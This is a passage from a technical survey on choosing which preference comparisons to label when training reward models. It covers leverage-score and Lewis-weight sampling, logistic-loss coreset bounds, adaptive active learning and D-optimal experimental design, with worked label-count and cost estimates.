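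With uniform sampling, q_i = 1/n and the expected value of ‖g‖² is (n/m) Σ τ_i z_i². Let K be n times the largest leverage score. Then the expected value is at most (K/m)‖z‖², and covering every direction takes order K log d draws. The label bound is K log d + K/ε, the leverage-sampling bound with K in place of d. For a fit within a constant factor of the best, the bound is of order K log d.

Chen and Price show that some pools need this many labels. Their example has K equally common kinds of comparison, only d of which are informative. In a preference pool, the uninformative ones would be pairs of responses with identical features. Uniform sampling uses all but a fraction d/K of its labels on these pairs, while leverage sampling never selects them.

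The ratio K/d therefore limits how much leverage sampling can improve on uniform sampling in these bounds. It is 1 when all scores are equal and 50 in the earlier pool of length and harmfulness comparisons. For polynomials in one variable, uniform sampling needs at least order d² labels, while leverage sampling needs order d log d.

For preference labels the gain can be much smaller than K/d. The term K/ε describes a worst case in which the large residuals are on the rows with the highest scores. If the squared residuals are about the same size everywhere, Σ τ_i z_i² is about d times their average, and the expected value of ‖g‖² under uniform sampling is about (d/m)‖z‖², the same as under leverage sampling. Noisy choices come close to this case. When people pick the better response between 60 and 80 percent of the time and the linear fit is exact, the average squared residual is between 0.64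 and 0.96 for every comparison. Leverage sampling then reduces the number of labels needed for coverage, but not the number needed to average out noise.

The length and harmfulness example shows what it does change. Suppose the pool is a thousand times larger, so that repeated draws are rare, and both weights are 0.4, so that in every comparison one response has a 70 percent chance of being chosen. The table gives the approximate outcome of 1,000 labels.

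| | Leverage sampling | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on length | 500 | 990 |
| Labels on harmfulness | 500 | 10 |
| Standard error of the length weight | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Standard error of the harmfulness weight | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| Mean squared error of predictions on the pool | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The two methods predict the pool equally well, but leverage sampling estimates the rare weight seven times as precisely and the common weight somewhat less precisely. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a developer who worries about harmful responses, but it doesn't help one who cares about average accuracy on the pool.

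K/d has to be measured for language-model features, and the closest evidence comes from pretraining text. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pick the web documents whose embeddings have the highest leverage relative to those already picked. Despite its name, the method takes the top scores instead of sampling, so the regression guarantee would not carry over if someone used it to choose comparisons. The selected documents had a Vendi score of 204, compared with 168 for random selection. This score measures how many distinct directions a dataset effectively covers.

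So some directions are rare in web text, but this doesn't show that K is large. If every document varies slightly in a direction, none of them gets a high score from it, because leverage scores don't depend on the units of the features. K/d is large only when a few rows account for most of the variation in some direction. Difference vectors may also behave differently from document embeddings, since subtracting the features of two answers to the same prompt removes much of what they share, such as the topic.

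### What noisy choices cost

The bounds are relative to the residual, which is large for preference labels. If people choose the better response 70 percent of the time in every comparison and the linear fit is exact, then x_i · θ* is 0.4 or −0.4, and the squared signal per comparison is 0.4² = 0.16. Each label is 1 or −1, so its square is 1 and the squared residual averages 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. This residual is all noise, since the model is correct.

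If the developer wants the squared prediction error to be a tenth of the signal, or 0.016 per comparison, ε has to be about 0.019, because the guarantee allows an error of ε × 0.84. With constants dropped, the term d/ε comes to about 52 labels per feature, or roughly 215,000 labels for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. At the 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates, these labels would cost between 21,500 and 150,500 dollars.

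The cost depends heavily on how often people agree with the better response:

| Better response chosen | Signal | Residual | Labels per feature | Labels for d = 768 | Labels for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 240 | 184,000 | 983,000 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 52 | 40,000 | 215,000 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 18 | 14,000 | 73,000 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 6 | 4,300 | 23,000 |

Raising agreement from 70 to 80 percent cuts the number of labels needed by two thirds. Removing the logarithm, as Chen and Price do, saves much less. For d = 4,096, the natural logarithm of d is about 8 and the noise term is 52, so with equal constants their improvement saves at most 14 percent. Uneven leverage scores also matter little because the noise term is so large. When noise is spread evenly, the K log d labels that uniform sampling needs for coverage exceed the 52d it needs to average out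 noise only if K/d is above 6.

If annotators would split 70 to 30 on every comparison in the pool, no selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed, because every label is equally noisy. Sending the same comparison to several annotators doesn't help either, since each answer counts as another label. The developer can use fewer labels only if the pool also contains comparisons with clearer answers that test the same features, or if the model can work with fewer features.

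### Spreading the sample out

Among leverage methods, pivotal sampling gives the largest measured improvement. Shimizu and colleagues run it as a knockout tournament that pairs similar comparisons first. If two comparisons have selection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, one is eliminated and the other advances with a selection probability of 0.7. If they have 0.7 and 0.6, one enters the sample and the other advances with the remaining 0.3. The odds in each match are set so that every comparison keeps its original overall chance of selection.

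Pivotal sampling needed fewer labels than independent leverage sampling across four simulation problems, and the difference grew with the accuracy required. It needed 21 to 31 percent fewer labels to reach twice the best possible loss, and 38 to 51 percent fewer to come within 10 percent of the best loss. For a model of an oscillating spring with two free parameters, pivotal sampling met the 10 percent target with 450 labels, while independent sampling needed 924.

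There are two reasons to expect spreading out the sample to help less with preference data. First, all four problems fit polynomials in only two or three parameters, so a sample can leave gaps that spreading it out will fill. Shimizu and colleagues doubt that their general bound can be improved when the points fill d dimensions, because any sample of order d log d points is then about as well spread as any other. Second, preference labels are noisy. In a simulation, the misfit at one point resembles the misfit nearby, so well-spaced samples tend to balance it out. But annotators' inconsistencies on two similar comparisons are largely independent, so spacing does not cancel them. At 70 percent agreement, these inconsistencies make up most of the residual.

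### When the weights are bounded

Limits on the weights can reduce the number of effective features, which would directly reduce the effect of noise. Reward models usually have such limits. For example, Das and colleagues cap the length of θ to keep the fit finite. In *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare the fit with the best θ that satisfies the constraint.

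Ordinary leverage sampling still works if the allowed weights form a convex set, as they do under a cap on length, and order d log d + d/ε labels suffice. The developer fits the sample without the constraint and then moves the predictions to the nearest ones that an allowed θ can produce. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never pushes them further apart, so this step does not magnify the error. Without convexity, this many labels may not be enough. If every weight must be exactly +1 or −1, some pools require order d/ε² labels from any algorithm, another factor of 52 at ε = 0.019.

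Gajjar and colleagues then use the constraint to choose the comparisons. They enclose the allowed weights in an ellipsoid, θᵀQθ ≤ 1 after centering, and replace the leverage score by

$$x_i^\top (X^\top X + \lambda Q)^{-1} x_i ,$$

where λ is a small fraction of the total error that the developer is willing to accept. For a cap B on the length of θ, Q is the identity matrix divided by B², and the formula gives the ridge leverage scores mentioned earlier. The new scores add up to an *effective dimension* that is never larger than d. With the best choice of ellipsoid, and again for convex constraints, this number replaces d in the label bound.

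When the weight vector's length is capped at B, a principal direction of the pool with eigenvalue s in XᵀX contributes s/(s + λ/B²) to the effective dimension. The largest total squared change in predictions that weights within the cap can make along that direction is sB². The contribution is near 1 if sB² is much larger than λ and near 0 if it is much smaller. If 100 of 4,096 directions have sB² = 100λ and the rest have sB² = λ/100, the effective dimension is about 99 + 40 = 139, and the label count falls in proportion. If sB² is much larger than λ in every direction, the cap barely reduces the label count.

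Setting λ requires a rough estimate of the best achievable loss before any labels arrive. This estimate is hard to get in most regression problems, but for preference labels the agreement rate between annotators gives a usable guess. For example, if the labels are 70 percent accurate and the linear model fits well, the loss is about 0.84 per comparison.

Gajjar and colleagues tested their new sampling scores on synthetic data and a heat-conduction model, not on human choices. In the heat problem, a polynomial with 35 bounded coefficients predicts the temperature at the middle of a rod, and each label requires solving a differential equation. With 35 labels drawn from 2,000 candidates, the new scores gave a median loss of 1.243 times the constrained optimum. Uniform sampling was the next best method at 1.330, ahead of both ordinary and ridge leverage scores at that number of labels. The advantage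 of the new scores shrank as the number of labels grew.

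## What changes when each label is a choice between two responses

Developers usually fit reward models with the logistic loss, not with least squares. With labels of +1 and −1 as before, let z_i = y_i (x_i · θ) be the *margin* of comparison i. The margin is positive when the model ranks the two responses the way the person did. The loss then takes the form

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ln\big(1 + e^{-z_i}\big).$$

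The logistic loss is about 10 for a comparison with a margin of −10, ln 2 (about 0.69) for a tie, and 0.00005 for a margin of 10. It grows almost linearly when the model is wrong and flattens out near zero when it is right. Squared error grows quadratically on both sides of a margin of 1. It is 121 for a margin of −10 and 81 for a margin of 10, because a prediction of 10 overshoots a label of 1.

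### Why preserving sums of squares is not enough

A sample can reproduce every sum of squares exactly and still give a logistic loss that is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the only feature is length. In 10,000 comparisons the first response is one sentence longer, and in one comparison it is 1,000 sentences longer because the language model got stuck in a loop. The squared length differences add up to 10,000 + 1,000,000, so that one comparison has a leverage score of 0.99. There is an 82 percent chance that twenty leverage-score draws all pick it. In that case the reweighted sum of squares is correct, but the reweighted sum of absolute values is 1,010 instead of 11,000. If people always choose the longer response, θ = −10 has a loss of about 110,000 on the pool and about 10,100 on the sample.

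For this reason, *On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues, 2018) questions the use of scores designed for squared loss. Its goal is a *coreset*, a small reweighted subset on which every θ has nearly the same loss as on the full data. The method samples in proportion to the square roots of the leverage scores and mixes in uniform sampling to cover the flat part of the loss. Before that mixing, taking square roots cuts the runaway comparison's share of the draws from 99 to 9 percent. But the square roots can add up to √(rn), which is about 27,700 for a million comparisons with 768 features, while the leverage scores add up to 768. One of the paper's bounds therefore grows with the square root of the pool size.

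### Lewis weights

*Lewis weights* avoid this growth. The ℓ1 Lewis weights of the pool are the numbers ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n that satisfy

$$\ell_i^2 = x_i^\top \Big( \sum_j \frac{x_j x_j^\top}{\ell_j} \Big)^{+} x_i \quad \text{for every } i .$$

The unknowns appear on both sides, but exactly one set of values solves the equations. If we divide each row x_j by √ℓ_j, ℓ_i is the ordinary leverage score of row i in the rescaled matrix, so the Lewis weights also add up to the rank r.

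With one feature, the solution is ℓ_i = |x_i| / Σ|x_j|, the comparison's share of the absolute sum. The runaway comparison gets 1/11, so about 18 of 20 draws are ordinary comparisons, and the reweighted absolute sum is exactly 11,000 whichever comparisons are drawn. In the earlier pool of length and harmfulness comparisons, Lewis weights and leverage scores are the same because all difference vectors in a given direction have the same length. They differ when a few long vectors share a direction with many short ones.

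To compute the weights, one starts from a guess, computes leverage scores of the rescaled matrix, updates the guess and repeats. Mai, Musco and Rao (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Coresets for Classification* and found that about five are enough in practice. For a labelling project, computing leverage scores five times instead of once adds a negligible amount of computation.

### From absolute values to the logistic loss

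Mai and colleagues start from a theorem of Michael Cohen and Richard Peng, which states that on the order of d/ε² Lewis draws, up to logarithmic factors, preserve Σ|x_i · θ| to within a factor of 1 ± ε for every θ at once. This is the subspace embedding theorem with absolute values in place of squares.

The next step extends the guarantee from the absolute value to the loss. A sample that misrepresents the pool also tends to disagree with a second, independent sample. Swapping a draw between the two samples flips the sign of its contribution to their difference, so it is enough to bound a sum in which each sampled term has a random sign. Cohen and Peng's proof bounds this signed sum for the terms x_i · θ. By a *contraction* theorem of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, applying a function with slope at most 1 that equals zero at zero to each term increases the signed sum by at most a factor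 of 2, in the averaged sense the proof needs. The logistic loss minus ln 2 is such a function.

What remains is the constant, ln 2 per comparison. The sample gets this right if its weights add up to about n. Lewis weights alone don't ensure this, because a comparison between two nearly identical responses has a tiny Lewis weight and would receive an enormous sampling weight if it were drawn. Mai and colleagues therefore sample in proportion to the larger of ℓ_i and 1/n. With L̃ as the reweighted loss on the sample, the result is

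$$|\tilde L(\theta) - L(\theta)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \Big( \sum_i |x_i \cdot \theta| + n \Big) \quad \text{for every } \theta ,$$

again with order d/ε² draws up to logarithms. This is an *additive* bound, since the permitted error does not shrink when the loss is small.

A *relative* bound permits an error of only εL(θ). To get one, Mai and colleagues use a measure of the labelled data that Munteanu and colleagues had introduced:

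$$\mu_y(X) = \sup_{\theta \ne 0} \frac{\text{sum of the positive margins}}{\text{sum of the negative margins, without their signs}} .$$

For a given θ, the ratio compares the total margin on comparisons that the model ranks correctly with the total on those it ranks wrongly. Reversing the sign of θ inverts the ratio, so μ is at least 1. It is large when some θ ranks almost all the comparisons as people did.

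A misranked comparison costs at least the size of its margin. The loss is therefore at least the sum of the wrong margins, which is at least Σ|x_i · θ| / (1 + μ). The loss is also at least of order n/μ. For it to fall well below n ln 2, most margins must be clearly positive. The correct margins then total at least order n, and the definition of μ forces the wrong ones to total at least order n/μ. The additive error is thus at most a constant times εμL(θ). Replacing ε by ε/μ gives a relative error of ε, and the number of draws becomes

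$$\frac{d\,\mu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The θ that minimizes the sample loss then has a pool loss within a factor (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) of the best possible.

Part of this label count comes from the method of proof, which shrinks ε by a factor of μ and so puts μ² in the bound. *Optimal bounds for $\ell_p$ sensitivity sampling via $\ell_2$ augmentation* (Munteanu and Omlor, 2024) avoids the square by bounding the relative error directly. Its sampling probability for each comparison combines three terms: μ times the largest share of the absolute sum that the comparison can account for under any θ, the comparison's leverage score, and a uniform part. The bound is then dμ/ε². For 768 features, μ = 9 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives about 690,000 labels. The formula of Mai and colleagues gives 6.2 million, and the d³μ³/ε⁴ of the 2018 paper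 gives about 3 × 10¹⁵.

Coresets cannot be much smaller in general. Dexter, Drineas and Khanna (2024) prove in *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* that when μ is bounded by a constant, some datasets require order d/ε² rows, up to logarithms. They also prove that for a fixed ε, any summary of the data, even one that isn't a subset, sometimes needs order dμ bits. The factor 1/ε² also appears in the simpler problem of regression with absolute errors, for which Musco and colleagues list matching bounds of d/ε². Least squares needs only d/ε.

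### Choosing queries with Lewis weights

Most coreset research addresses a different problem, in which the labels are already available and the aim is to save computing time. The method of Mai and colleagues also works for buying labels because Lewis weights, like leverage scores, do not depend on y. (Related guarantees cover single-index models, in which the average label is some other function of x · θ.)

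Mai and colleagues tested their method, Lewis sampling, on three standard classification datasets: web pages that may be spam, forest plots with different tree types, and network connections that may be attacks. Each had between 350,000 and 581,000 points and between 41 and 127 features. They compared the loss of a model fit to each sample with that of a model fit to all the data, and took the median over 100 runs. Lewis sampling usually did far better than uniform sampling. It did better than square-root-leverage sampling on the network data and about the same or slightly worse on the other two datasets.

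The network data had the highest estimated μ, at 35.18, compared with 4.39 for web spam and 1.86 for forests. This fits the theory, because the bound for Lewis weights grows more slowly with μ. But there were only three datasets, and the network data also had the least uniform Lewis weights, which alone could explain the advantage over uniform sampling. None of the datasets contained preferences. Difference vectors from a language model may have much more even weights than the network data, in which case all of these methods would be close to uniform sampling.

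### When annotators agree

In the earlier one-feature pool, every difference vector is 1. If a share p of annotators (at least half) choose the first response, then for any positive θ the correct margins add up to pnθ and the wrong margins to (1 − p)nθ, so μ = p/(1 − p). This makes μ about 2.3 when 70 percent of annotators agree, 19 when 95 percent agree, and infinite when all of them agree. The relative bound therefore gets worse as annotators agree more.

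This happens because the smallest achievable loss approaches zero, and the bound measures error as a fraction of the loss. The table shows this for the one-feature pool with a target of ε = 0.01.

| Agreement | μ | Smallest loss per comparison | Labels to preserve the loss of every θ within 1% | Labels to fit within 1% of the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.61 | 23,000 | 82 |
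| 95% | 19 | 0.20 | 190,000 | 250 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.056 | 990,000 | 890 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | no bound | no minimum |

The fourth column follows from the loss at a very large θ, which is close to θ times the number of dissenting labels. A sample of m labels estimates that number with a relative standard deviation of √(μ/m), so a relative error of ε takes μ/ε² labels. This matches the linear dependence on μ that Munteanu and Omlor prove. The last column uses the standard large-sample result that the loss of a one-parameter fit to m labels typically exceeds the minimum by about 1/(2m) per comparison. That excess does not depend on p, so more agreement makes the target stricter without making the fit worse in absolute terms.

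The two label columns differ by a factor of several hundred or more because a coreset has to be accurate for every θ, including values that no developer would consider. This is a much stronger guarantee than someone who only wants a good fit needs. For preference data, the coreset bounds are therefore more useful for understanding how the difficulty changes with d and μ than for deciding how many labels to collect.

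Perfect agreement makes the bound useless, even though a single label with weight n reproduces the loss for every θ. But nobody knows in advance that agreement is perfect. Suppose one person in a million dissents, so μ is 999,999. A sample that misses the dissenter has no finite best fit, and as θ grows, the loss on the dissenter's comparison grows without limit. A relative guarantee has to rule this out, which takes a number of labels comparable to the whole pool. Least squares avoids this problem because missing the dissenter only changes its fit from 0.999998 to 1, which raises the total squared error by about one part in a million.

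Munteanu and colleagues prove that this difficulty applies to every sampling method. Even with two features, some datasets have no coreset smaller than order n/log n. They encode a string of bits in the data so that anyone with an accurate coreset could recover any chosen bit, which is impossible if the coreset is much smaller than this bound.

μ can be infinite even when people disagree on most of the pool. Suppose that, in the pool of 990 length and 10 harmfulness comparisons, people split evenly on length but always choose the less harmful response. A θ with zero weight on length and a negative weight on harmfulness gives the length comparisons zero margin and all ten harmfulness comparisons positive margins, so μ is infinite. If the person labeling one of those ten chooses the more harmful response, μ is 9. Because μ is a maximum over all directions, one feature on which people agree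 is enough to make it large, and a model with thousands of features is more likely to contain one.

### What the additive bound still gives

The additive bound does not contain μ, so it holds at any level of agreement. If a cap on θ keeps the average size of the reward advantages at 3 or below, the sample loss is within 4ε per comparison of the pool loss, and the pool loss of the fit from the sample is within 8ε per comparison of that of the best allowed fit. For ε = 0.01, that gap is at most 0.08, so if the best allowed fit has a loss of 0.05 per comparison, the sample's fit has a loss of at most 0.13. Each misranked comparison has a loss of at least 0.69, so the sample's fit misranks at most 19 percent of the comparisons.

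That is a usable statement about accuracy, but it requires many labels. With 768 features and ε = 0.01, d/ε² is 7.7 million labels, even ignoring constants and logarithms. At 77,000 labels, ε is 0.1 and the permitted gap is 0.8, which is more than the loss of a model that gives every response the same reward.

A penalty on θ also avoids this problem, because it keeps the smallest loss away from zero. *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of ‖θ‖²/k to the average loss. In the one-feature pool with perfect agreement and k = 100, the best θ is about 2.8 and the smallest penalized loss is 0.14. For the logistic loss, the paper proves that order k/ε² samples give a relative error of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and that some datasets need this many. The bound does not depend on d or μ. If the difference vectors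 have bounded length, uniform sampling is enough.

This result weakens the case for Lewis weights, since a developer needs a cap or penalty anyway to keep the fit finite. How much weaker the case becomes depends on k. Suppose the difference vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all d directions. The average squared reward advantage is then ‖θ‖²/d, so typical advantages of 2 require ‖θ‖² = 4d. Keeping the penalty at 0.04 or less requires k to be at least 100d, so k/ε² again grows in proportion to the number of features. Mai and colleagues' experiments used a penalty of ½‖θ‖² on the total loss, which corresponds to k = 2n, or about a million. With so weak a penalty, the theorem for uniform sampling guarantees little, and Lewis sampling often still did much better than uniform sampling in those tests.

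### Finding μ requires labels

Munteanu and colleagues conjectured that μ is hard to compute and gave a method to approximate it. Dexter and colleagues refuted the conjecture by showing that, when μ is finite, a linear program with 2n variables and 4n constraints gives its exact value. In their simulations, the upper and lower bounds from the earlier method were often far from the exact value, so the estimates of 1.86, 4.39 and 35.18 may be inaccurate. Dexter and colleagues considered the linear program too large to solve for a dataset of 100,654 points, so they used 16,384 points instead.

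For someone deciding how many labels to buy, the greater obstacle is that the number of draws depends on μ, and the linear program for μ takes the labels y as an input. The Lewis weights determine only which comparisons to draw. A small pilot batch does not solve this, because if it has no more comparisons than features and their difference vectors are linearly independent, some θ ranks every pair correctly whatever the labels are. With 768 features, a pilot of 768 such comparisons always gives μ = ∞. Developers therefore have to guess μ, or add labels until accuracy on a separate test set stops improving.

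### Letting the labels guide the next query

Adaptive selection can save far more labels than any of these methods when most comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. Suppose the first response in every comparison contains one factual error, and in comparison i it also contains i more useful details than the second, with i running from 1 to N. The first response's reward advantage is a(i − t), where t is the number of extra details needed to make up for the error and a is between 1 and 2. Labels are predictable when i is far from t. Even with a = 1, people make the same choice 99.3 percent of the time when i and t differ by 5.

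Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025), in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, use a pool of this form to compare adaptive and uniform selection. An adaptive learner can find t by binary search, using on the order of log N · log log N labels. It asks several people about the middle comparison, discards half of the range, and repeats. Uniform sampling needs on the order of N labels for the same accuracy, because only a few of the N comparisons are close enough to t to be informative.

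Leverage scores do not help here because they are computed from X, which contains no information about t, the point where people switch from one response to the other. In this pool, the scores are about 4/N at the two ends and 1/N in the middle, and they sum to 2. If t is near the middle, leverage sampling therefore picks the informative comparisons about half as often as uniform sampling does.

Binary search works in this example because the candidates lie along a line. For general features, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues keeps a probability distribution over all allowed θ. At each step, it requests a label for the comparison on which the candidates' predictions differ most from their average. It then raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the label and lowers the probability of the others.

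A single label can be uninformative even when the candidates disagree completely. Suppose half of them are certain that the first response wins, half are certain that it loses, and each response actually wins half the time. The candidates' average prediction is correct, so one answer gives no expected progress towards the truth. Two answers differ half the time, and a differing pair rules out both groups. The algorithm therefore requests every label twice.

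The theorem compares this algorithm with the best possible one for the same pool. Let m* be the smallest number of labels with which any method could reach a root-mean-square error of ε/2 in the predicted probabilities, with 99 percent confidence, whatever the true θ. The algorithm reaches an error of at most 17ε with probability at least 0.7, using at most

$$d^2 \cdot \mathrm{poly}(m^*) \cdot \text{logarithmic factors}$$

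labels. The polynomial matters a great deal, because the proof gives it a degree of 32. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the true dependence is quadratic or even linear. As it stands, the theorem is no help with a budget. It does ensure that when the best method needs only about log N labels, as in the example, the algorithm needs d² times a power of log N and not a number proportional to N.

For their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler version that collects each label once and has no such guarantee. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a fixed accuracy on the training set. The first dataset is synthetic, with 100 features and a true logistic model. The second has 166 features measured on molecules, and the task is to identify which molecules are musks.

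| Method | Synthetic data, 82.5% accuracy | Musk data, 92.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified adaptive algorithm | 601 | 249 |
| Earlier adaptive method (ACED) | 889 | 762 |
| Uniform sampling | 961 | 676 |
| Leverage-score sampling | 1,024 | 656 |

The adaptive algorithm needed 37 percent fewer labels than uniform sampling on the synthetic data and 63 percent fewer on the musk data. Leverage-score sampling was within 7 percent of uniform sampling on both. That small difference is expected on the synthetic data, because the points are spread evenly over a cube and have nearly equal leverage scores. The musk result is more encouraging for adaptive selection, since those labels were not generated from a logistic model. But the earlier adaptive method did worse than uniform sampling on the musk data, so adaptivity alone was not enough.

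The guarantee for the adaptive algorithm requires a well-specified model and independent answers to repeated queries. The coreset theorems are agnostic, so they hold even when preferences form cycles. A developer who expects conflicting tastes therefore has to choose between the coreset guarantee, which still holds in that case, and the adaptive algorithm, which may need far fewer labels if tastes don't conflict.

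How many labels can be saved also depends on how uncertain the comparisons are. A label's information about θ is proportional to σ(x · θ)(1 − σ(x · θ)), the weight in the Fisher information. This weight is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0066 at a reward difference of 5, so in the example with a = 1, a label at t gives as much information as about 38 labels at a distance of 5. If people choose the better response between 60 and 80 percent of the time throughout the pool, the weight only ranges from 0.24 to 0.16, and knowing which comparisons are closest to an even split reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1.5.

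## Which comparisons reveal most about the reward weights

We assume from here on that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that for some true θ the first response wins comparison i with probability p_i = σ(x_i · θ). A developer who knew θ could calculate, before collecting any labels, how precisely the labels for any set of comparisons would determine θ. Statisticians call the search for the best set *optimal experimental design*. The best design matches leverage-score sampling in some pools but avoids comparisons with high leverage scores in others.

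### Fisher information

With labels of 1 and 0, the loss of a single comparison has gradient (p_i − y_i)x_i and second derivative p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_iᵀ. The label drops out of the second derivative. Summing over the labelled comparisons gives the *Fisher information*

$$I(\theta) = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top .$$

In directions where the Fisher information matrix I(θ) is large, the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from the best fit, so the labels rule out more of the other values the weights could take. With many labels, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal, with mean equal to the true weights θ and covariance I(θ)⁻¹. The estimated reward difference for a comparison x then has variance xᵀI(θ)⁻¹x.

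The information a comparison adds is proportional to the squared length of its feature-difference vector times p(1 − p), the variance of its label, where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first option. *Reviving The Classics* illustrates the effect of label variance with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

*D-optimal* design ranks sets of comparisons by a single number, the determinant of I(θ). The values of θ that remain plausible after labelling fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det I(θ), so the set with the largest determinant leaves the smallest volume. In the pool of length and harmfulness comparisons, if all choices are about equally uncertain, k harmfulness labels out of 20 give a determinant proportional to k(20 − k). The product is 100 with ten labels of each kind, 19 with one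 harmfulness label and 0 with none.

*A-optimal* design minimizes the trace of I(θ)⁻¹, which is the total variance of the estimated weights, and *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest variance of any estimated reward difference. Counting length in words instead of hundreds of words can change the A-optimal choice but not the D-optimal one, because a change of units multiplies every determinant by the same factor. With fewer labels than features, every determinant is zero. *Reviving The Classics* handles this case by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the information matrix, much as ridge leverage scores do.

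### The gradient of the determinant is a leverage score

Give each comparison a weight w_i and let M(w) = Σ w_j x_j x_jᵀ, which is the information matrix for ordinary linear regression. Adding a small weight t to comparison i multiplies det M(w) by 1 + t x_iᵀM(w)⁻¹x_i, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \log\det M(w) = x_i^\top M(w)^{-1} x_i .$$

When every weight is 1, M(w) is XᵀX and the derivative is exactly the leverage score τ_i. For binary choices, the same calculation gives

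$$p_i(1-p_i)\; x_i^\top \Big(\sum_j w_j\, p_j(1-p_j)\, x_j x_j^\top\Big)^{-1} x_i ,$$

which, with every weight at 1, is the leverage score of comparison i after multiplying each row x_j by √(p_j(1 − p_j)). If every choice in the pool were an even split, the factors of ¼ would cancel and leave the ordinary leverage score.

*Reviving The Classics* uses this gradient as a shortcut, because searching all subsets for the largest determinant is intractable. It starts from the full pool and either keeps the comparisons with the largest gradients or samples in proportion to the gradients. The sampling version is leverage-score sampling on the rescaled rows, though the paper arrives at it from experimental design and not from linear algebra. (Its experiments with language models put D-optimal selection among the best of eight rules.)

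Labelling only the comparisons with the largest gradients can leave a feature without any labels. In the two-feature pool, the ten largest gradients all belong to harmfulness comparisons, so if only ten comparisons were labelled, none would be on length and the determinant would be zero. This happens because the gradient at the full pool measures how replaceable a comparison is among all the others, labelled or not. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, suggest measuring replaceability against the comparisons already selected. A greedy rule based on that score switches to length as soon as harmfulness has more labels than length.

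### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

A *design* λ assigns each comparison a share λ_i of the labels, with shares that add up to 1. Let M(λ) = Σ λ_i x_i x_iᵀ, and suppose the pool covers all d directions. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that three statements about a design are equivalent. In the form that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses for preference data, they are:

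- λ maximizes det M(λ), so it is D-optimal.
- λ minimizes the largest value of x_iᵀM(λ)⁻¹x_i, so it is G-optimal.
- The largest value of x_iᵀM(λ)⁻¹x_i equals d.

The number d appears because the average of x_iᵀM(λ)⁻¹x_i, weighted by each comparison's share of the labels, is the trace of M(λ)⁻¹M(λ), which is d for any design. The largest value cannot be below the average, and in an optimal design every comparison that receives labels has a value of exactly d. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that this makes a proposed design easy to check without comparing it with all the others. In the two-feature pool, putting half the labels on length and half on harmfulness gives every comparison a value of 2, so that split is optimal. Uniform sampling gives the harmfulness comparisons a value of 100.

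In general, the largest value under uniform sampling is nτ_max, which is the K in the least-squares bounds. K/d is therefore also the ratio of the worst variance under uniform sampling to the worst variance under the best design. For binary choices, the theorem holds with √(p_i(1 − p_i)) x_i in place of x_i. With 768 features and 50,000 labels on comparisons that are all close to even, a D-optimal design gives every estimated reward difference in the pool a standard error of at most about 0.25.

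One way to compute a D-optimal design is to start from equal shares, λ_i = 1/n, and repeatedly replace λ_i by λ_i x_iᵀM(λ)⁻¹x_i/d. *Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* (2026) explains that the optimal design is a fixed point of this map. The first step gives τ_i/d, the leverage-score distribution, so leverage-score sampling is one step of this algorithm. The paper also identifies the optimal shares, multiplied by d, as the ℓ∞ member of the Lewis-weight family. The ℓ1 weights for the logistic loss belong to the same family.

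In the two-feature pool, one step reaches the optimum. In the pool with 10,000 one-sentence differences in length and one difference of 1,000 sentences, the first step puts 99 percent of the labels on the 1,000-sentence comparison, and further steps push its share towards 100 percent. This allocation is right for linear regression with equal noise everywhere, because the largest difference determines the slope most precisely. It makes no sense for a choice between two responses, because the winner of the 1,000-sentence comparison is already known.

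### Why longer difference vectors stop helping

Suppose the reward rises by 1 per unit along some direction, and a comparison's difference vector has length s in that direction. The comparison's leverage relative to a fixed information matrix grows as s², although its score within a pool that contains it can't exceed 1. Its information is s²p(1 − p), where p = σ(s). As s increases, p(1 − p) eventually shrinks much faster than s² grows, so the information falls toward zero.

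| Length s | Chance that the better response wins | Leverage, relative to s = 1 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 5.8 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 36 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 100 | 0.005 |

Setting the derivative of the information to zero gives s tanh(s/2) = 2, so the information peaks at s ≈ 2.4. Increasing s from there to 6 raises the leverage about sixfold but reduces the information to about a fifth of its peak.

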